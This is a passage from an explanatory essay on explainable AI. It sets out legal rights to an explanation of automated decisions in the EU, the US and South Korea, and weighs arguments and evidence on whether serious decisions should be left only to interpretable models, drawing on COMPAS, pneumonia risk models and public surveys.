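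The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and it is fairly modest. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a lender can simply state "length of residence". But lenders must give the real reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

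The commentary also suggests that a lender using a scorecard can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each feature with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The following table makes both comparisons, using invented averages, for the applicant who scored 50 on the five-feature scorecard.

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
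|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Share of income spent on debt | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| Average age of accounts | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Accounts in good standing | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 66 |

She is below average only for late payments when compared with applicants who barely passed, but for both late payments and debt when compared with all applicants. The lender could give one reason or two, depending on which comparison it used. If it used the first, the notice wouldn't mention debt, even though she would have got the loan if she had spent less than a fifth of her income on it. A list of principal reasons can therefore leave out something that would have changed the result.

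A neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one has to find the reasons by experiment or by a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which can misidentify them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2022 that complex algorithms did not excuse lenders from giving reasons. The bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exemption for complex models.

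If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, and entitles her to get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the report wrongly includes another customer's missed payments, these rights may help her more than a description of the model would.

### South Korea and the limits of what is feasible

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It puts special duties on businesses that supply or use "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applications. One of the Act's general principles is that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a system's final result. The businesses must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training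 data. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

These duties apply only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean bank using a neural network could presumably say that nobody knows how to explain a score of 71 in more detail, whereas the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse. The Korean limit better reflects what designers can do, but it gives banks less reason to choose systems they can explain. Since March 2024, Koreans have also had a separate right under the country's data protection law to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

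### One decision or the whole system?

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation using the data | Person the data concern | The general logic of automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 15, as interpreted by the CJEU | Organisation using the data | Person who asks | How it used her data in a decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output |
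| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of one decision |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Refused applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Business behind a high-impact system | Affected person | The result and the main criteria behind it |
| Expert group's definition | Not specified | Person not skilled in the art | "Functionality and operations" |

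The legal requirement closest to the expert group's definition is the notice under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which describes a system in general terms and in plain language. Most people see this notice as a paragraph in a privacy policy. Once a decision has gone against someone, lawmakers mostly require an explanation of that decision instead. Article 13 of the AI Act also resembles the definition in that it makes transparency a property of the system, but this transparency is meant for the deployer.

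None of these rules requires that a layperson be able to understand how a system works before it can be used. A lender could write an adequate American notice from the scorecard with 300 engineered features by naming the four that counted most against the applicant. Conversely, if a bank used a chatbot to assess loans, telling a refused applicant that the chatbot predicts the next word would not meet the bank's duty under the GDPR.

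### Is a right to explanation a useful remedy?

Edwards and Veale doubt that a right to an explanation would help many people, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. People who click through privacy policies are in a similar position, since the law gives them a choice they can rarely exercise well. Edwards and Veale call the belief that transparency will solve the problem a "transparency fallacy".

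Edwards and Veale also argue that many harms affect groups. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered her score can't tell from this whether the bank's network treats women or people from her neighbourhood worse than others. Some people never learn that a decision was made, for example because an algorithm didn't show them a job advertisement. They would put more effort into measures that don't depend on individual complaints, such as risk assessment before a system is used, certification, and scrutiny by regulators and other organisations.

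CK's case supports them. She had already won a final decision when the Vienna court wrote to the CJEU in February 2022, and the answer took three years. The case then had to return to Vienna for the court to apply the ruling. Few people would go through this over a phone contract for €10 a month. The AI Act also lets people complain to a national authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several EU countries have yet to appoint the authorities they need.

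The usual reply is that people can't use their other rights without an explanation. BEUC quotes the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." A manual for businesses from the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it held that an explanation must enable people to understand and challenge a decision.

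This reply convincingly shows that a person needs an explanation to contest a decision, since only the applicant can spot a missed payment that isn't hers. But Edwards and Veale's main complaint is that an explanation is seldom enough.

Lawmakers could also reduce the burden on individuals. American lenders must contact refused applicants without waiting for a request, although they may at first say only that reasons are available. BEUC wants European deployers to provide explanations automatically, and wants any deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline.

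An applicant who did miss two payments may have nothing to contest, but the explanation can still save her the expense of a hopeless complaint. In another case cited by BEUC, the CJEU said that people should have the relevant facts so they can decide whether there is any point in going to court.

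## Should serious decisions be left only to systems that can be explained?

A hospital that used only explainable systems might have to turn down a more accurate one, and some patients could die as a result. How much harm such a rule would do depends on how much less accurate the models people can read are. Rudin thinks they are often just as accurate. She calls it a myth that accurate models have to be complicated, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns hold meaningful facts such as age, income or number of arrests. She had worked on many applications in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance and had not found a serious decision that needed a complete black box.

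### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the American courts' tool for predicting reoffending. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which she co-wrote, presents a program called CORELS that learns short lists of if-then rules. The researchers gave it the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. It had to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. In seven of ten tests it produced this list or an equivalent one:

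- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS gives every possible list a penalty and looks for the lowest:

penalty = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

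The researchers set λ to 0.005 and trained on about 6,217 cases at a time, so an extra rule had to prevent about 31 mistakes to be worth adding. There are nearly 1.8 million ways to put three of 122 possible conditions in order, and far more for longer lists. CORELS avoids checking them all by dropping every list whose first rules already have a higher penalty than the best complete list so far, since adding rules can't lower that penalty. It can therefore prove that no other list made from the same conditions would do better.

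In each test, the researchers trained CORELS on nine-tenths of the records and checked it on the rest. On average, the rule lists made correct predictions for 66.5 per cent of people, and COMPAS for 66.0 per cent. The difference is much smaller than the variation between tests, so neither was clearly more accurate. Both were poor predictors. Since 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge, predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been correct for 54 per cent.

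The comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than people often assume. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin believes, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. The result therefore suggests that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, but it doesn't suggest that three rules can match a neural network. The rule lists also had the advantage of learning from the same county's records. However, Rudin cites other studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

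A short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of COMPAS assessments will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a list that needs only age, sex and earlier offences.

People can also see what is objectionable about the list. It predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences, only because of his age and sex. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts new charges for black people much more often than for white people, although it doesn't use race. Readable rules can still be unfair, but a defence lawyer could point to the first rule and ask a judge whether it is a good reason to keep somebody in jail.

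### How far does the claim extend?

Readable models have done well at the bank's problem of predicting who will repay. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes were no more accurate than readable models on FICO's data. Her team ignored the instruction to build a black box, entered a readable model and won a prize.

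She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair notes and accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The researchers gained much more by studying a model's results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. This is easier with a model they can read, an advantage that a comparison on fixed data doesn't measure.

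Rudin gives a technical reason why simple models might often do well. Many different models can usually fit a limited set of data with nearly the same accuracy. She calls this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a given problem, or that anyone can find it in reasonable time.

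More recent work partly supports her. Sven Kruschel and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), compared readable and opaque models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. But black boxes for tabular data have improved too. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, on average outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A bank can't tell from an average which model will be best on its own records, so it has to try both kinds.

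The claim is much weaker for images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so there are no meaningful columns to build rules from, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains. Her group built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The final score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons do produce the answer. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. However, many layers of ordinary neural network compute how similar two heads are, and nobody can interpret those layers, so the user can see which images the network compared but not always which features made them similar.

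Nobody has yet built a readable model that can write or answer questions like a chatbot, and Rudin's argument was about prediction and classification. Even so, a language model doesn't have to make the final decision. A bank could use one to extract facts from an applicant's letters, let the applicant correct those facts, and then enter them into a scorecard.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

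Readable models have also helped researchers find errors that accuracy figures did not show. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe one case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the best neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum FICO uses, reached 0.77. On another dataset, the networks led by only about 0.02.

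The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too dangerous to use. A less accurate system had learned readable rules from one of the datasets, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often than the others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide to send such patients home, they would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

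A hypothetical example shows why the accuracy figures could not reveal this problem. Suppose 1,000 asthma patients went to intensive care and 50 died. A model that gave each of them a 5 per cent risk would be exactly right and do well on new records from the same hospitals. But if 20 per cent of such patients would die at home, the model's estimate would be four times too low for the decision it was supposed to guide.

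The researchers found the rule that asthma was protective by reading another model, not by explaining a neural network. They inferred that the more accurate neural networks must have learned it from the same data. They knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. A network might, for example, have learned that pregnancy was protective because pregnant women also got aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

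Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a small table for each of a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the table for one pair of features. A patient whose total is −2.2 has about a 10 per cent risk of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the total, which raises this patient's risk to about 23 per cent or more. A doctor can see this on the temperature curve and redraw the curve if it makes no medical sense.

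| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The newer model was at least as accurate as the opaque tree models, apart from a negligible difference on the second task. It also showed that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain seemed to have a lower risk, probably because they too got care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease.

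These patterns went unnoticed in the earlier study, even though it used logistic regression because people could read it. Either the model's weights didn't show them or nobody looked closely enough. A readable model gives experts a chance to find a mistake, but they need to know enough medicine to recognise it.

These models are readable mainly for specialists. A layperson could follow one curve but hardly a whole model, since the one for pneumonia has 56 terms and the one for returning patients has 4,456. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that added most to the risk, and they concede that six terms don't give a full explanation.

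### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medicine has never required the explanations that critics demand of AI. Under a definition he quotes from the days of expert systems, justifying a system's actions means showing that they are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". That takes knowledge of causes, which doctors often lack. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without fully understanding why it works. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, it can be more important to verify that something works than to explain how.

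Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Doctors who bled their patients could explain in detail how this was supposed to restore the balance of bodily fluids. A hospital that chose a treatment because it was better explained, over one that was better tested, would sometimes make the same kind of mistake.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that existing explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient, though they accept that developers can use them to find faults. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that influenced a model most. If it highlights part of a lung, a doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough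 testing on patients from the same hospital and from elsewhere.

Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues about heat maps. She shows two nearly identical ones for the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. Rudin concludes that people should replace the black box, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that people should test it. For X-rays, where a fully readable model may not be available, testing is the easier advice to follow.

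Validation can't always replace explanation, even in medicine. In the asthma case, testing the model on old records from other hospitals would not have revealed the danger if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could have revealed it, but only by putting those patients at risk. The doctors recognised the danger from one readable rule.

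The comparison with drugs has another weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model may depend on local details that nobody has noticed. Rudin describes a neural network that learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a network could become much less accurate if a hospital bought new equipment. Testing in several hospitals may reveal such faults, but the hospitals would have to repeat the tests whenever the equipment, the patients or the model changed.

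London's argument also depends on being able to observe the outcome. A doctor can usually find out whether a patient recovered, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can't directly check whether its refusals were right. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score never learns what the defendant would have done if released. In these cases there is less validation to rely on, and the person affected has more reason to ask for an explanation.

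A more accurate black box may not lead to better decisions when people have the final say. Suppose a black box is correct for 92 of 100 patients, and doctors always follow it because they have no basis for disagreeing. A readable model is correct for 88, but the doctors catch six of its 12 mistakes and wrongly overrule it once, so they make 93 correct decisions. If they caught only three mistakes and still wrongly overruled it once, they would make 90 correct decisions, and the black box would be the better choice.

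COMPAS shows what can go wrong when people can't see inside a tool. It ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it's left out. But a visible calculation doesn't reliably help people spot errors, as the example of the apartment with three bathrooms showed. A hospital choosing between models would therefore have to measure how well its doctors decide with each one.

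### What do people want an explanation for?

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want an explanation for its own sake. They want to know that a decision was justified, that a system doesn't discriminate, or what to do when a person and a machine disagree. An explanation may help, but so may other methods. An auditor can look for discrimination by comparing decisions about men and women, even if nobody understands the model.

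Krishnan's argument is a useful correction to the habit of prescribing explanation for every problem with AI. For the refused applicant, though, one of the other methods looks very much like an explanation. To find out that one of the missed payments isn't hers, she needs to know that the bank counted two against her, but not how the network combined them with 19 other features. The argument is therefore more convincing against a demand to understand whole models than against a duty to give reasons for a refusal.

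In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues that some decisions need explaining and others don't, regardless of who or what makes them. The catch is that a person can judge an explanation only by knowing which considerations are acceptable. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her religion, she knows this is wrong because people have already settled that religion shouldn't count. But if people know which considerations should count, Robbins says, they can program them directly and don't need an opaque learning system. If they don't know, he argues, they shouldn't give the decision to a machine whose considerations are also unknown.

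Robbins is right that an explanation is little use to people who don't know what would make it a good one. But knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that late payments matter and religion doesn't, yet not know whether a late payment should lower an applicant's score by 5 points or 15. A training procedure can calculate that from past loans, and the bank can then read the result. So his argument supports restricting the features and using a readable model, but not avoiding machine learning.

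A black box may be acceptable for decisions that people can check in other ways. If a program marks a spot on a scan as possible cancer and a biopsy then settles the question, the patient loses little by not knowing why the program marked it. A program that decides who gets no biopsy is more worrying, because no biopsy will reveal its mistakes.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

A rule that only explainable systems may make serious decisions would exclude many human beings if applied consistently. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers asked to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and when asked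 whether its position had mattered, almost all of them said no.

Professional training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods despite good evidence for them. A loan officer who says that an applicant "didn't seem reliable" may be sincere and still not know what influenced him.

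John Zerilli and colleagues conclude in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many demands for transparent AI apply a double standard. People explain each other's decisions by citing beliefs, goals and reasons, without asking a judge, for example, to describe what her neurons did. Zerilli and his colleagues see no good grounds for asking for more detail from an algorithm than from a judge.

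Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), at least for some kinds of situation, and apply their argument to automated transport. A self-driving car that ignores a stop sign with stickers on it shows why they may be right. One explanation could be that the car believed there was no stop sign and wanted to keep going. People accept this sort of explanation from a human driver, but it wouldn't help an engineer prevent another accident.

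There are other reasons to treat machines differently from people. A biased loan officer affects the people who come to his desk, and the next officer may judge them differently, but a bank's network can apply the same mistake to every applicant in the country. People also know roughly how other people go wrong, because they have spent their lives among them, but they have no such experience with a network that treats the word "portable" on an X-ray as evidence of disease.

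A machine's decisions are also easier to test than a person's. The bank can run its network again without the missed payments and see what changes, but it can't make a loan officer forget an applicant's accent and judge her again. Because such tests are often possible, it is reasonable to demand more evidence from a network than from a person, but not an explanation that nobody can produce.

*Explainable AI*, a 2019 Royal Society briefing, adds that human decisions often come with safeguards such as audits and other forms of accountability. A defendant who thinks a judge was biased can appeal without first learning how the judge's mind works. A comparison between the judge and software should therefore include the court of appeal.

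An organisation may also exaggerate how mysterious its software is. After one allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

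### What the public would choose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how two citizens' juries in the UK weighed accuracy against explanation in February 2019. The 36 jurors, broadly typical of the English population, heard expert witnesses and discussed the question for five days. They then chose among three imaginary systems in each of four situations. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

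| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For kidney transplants, jurors thought patients mainly needed to know that they had a match. One compared it to winning the lottery, where nobody cares what order the balls came out in. For hiring, they doubted that there was a single best candidate, and valued feedback that would help an applicant do better next time. They argued most passionately about criminal justice, where they thought an explanation was important for fairness and could help an offender change.

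Even in criminal justice, fewer than half of the jurors chose the fully explained system, but 28 of the 36 wanted at least a partial explanation. The witnesses may have contributed to the differences between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, who spoke for the people affected. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

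The organisers also had to assume that accuracy and explanation conflict. This is reasonable for brain scans but doubtful for predicting who will reoffend, where three rules predicted as well as COMPAS. Many jurors were willing to give up accuracy for an explanation of predictions about reoffending, though they might not have had to.

Nussberger and colleagues ran surveys and experiments with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. They defined explainable AI much as the expert group did, to mean that "an AI's decision can be explained in non-technical terms". On a scale from 1 to 5, representative samples rated the importance of explainability at an average of 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in the UK, across a wide range of uses of AI. In a smaller American survey about 20 uses, people cared most about explanations for uses such as reviewing parole and least for organising photographs.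 In another study, people rated explanations almost as highly when a system was 90 per cent accurate as when it was 60 per cent accurate.

The researchers then had people choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end stood for a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain, and the other for a completely explainable AI that was not accurate at all. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans used the slider for five decisions, including vaccine allocation and hiring. They preferred accuracy on average, but the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned the other way. Higher stakes made the preference for accuracy slightly stronger, although people had also said that explanations matter more when the stakes are high.

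The wording may have favoured accuracy, because the instructions described an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. Few people would also want a system that is never right, however well somebody could explain it. The jurors had more realistic options and several days to consider them, so their votes are probably more useful to policymakers, even though there were few jurors. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots may answer differently.

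Doctors might choose differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked what they would give up for it. Doctors may have to answer for a decision, which gives them a reason of their own to want an explanation.

### A rule that depends on the alternatives

People who object to black boxes don't have to call for a complete ban. Rudin suggests that, for certain serious decisions, nobody should use a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. This rule would go further than the duty in European law to explain a decision, which leaves a bank, for example, free to choose its model. The rule would probably end the sale of secret tools for predicting reoffending, and possibly the sale of some credit scores. A hospital could keep using an opaque program to analyse brain scans unless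 somebody built an equally accurate readable one.

Rudin admits that this rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from developing useful systems. She also proposes a weaker one, under which anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. This would be easy to enforce and would address a common failing. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. Under the weaker rule, a bank would have to try building one so that it could report its accuracy alongside that of the black box.

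Somebody would have to decide which decisions are serious. Sokol and Flach want the balance between accuracy and explanation to depend on the stakes, and contrast a car's autopilot with an app that recommends food. High stakes alone don't determine whether a system should have to be explainable, because they make errors more harmful as well as explanations more important. It also matters whether anyone can check the outcome, and whether the person affected might need to contest it. A stroke diagnosis and a prison sentence are both serious, but doctors can usually find out later whether the diagnosis was right.

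Regulators would also need to define "equally accurate" carefully. If they had compared the pneumonia models by AUC alone, the neural networks would have scored highest, and part of their score would have come from correct predictions about asthma patients who were already in intensive care. A hospital should therefore first check whether its test measures what matters for the decision it has to make. If it can't tell from its records, a slightly higher score is a poor reason to choose a black box over a model that doctors can read and correct.
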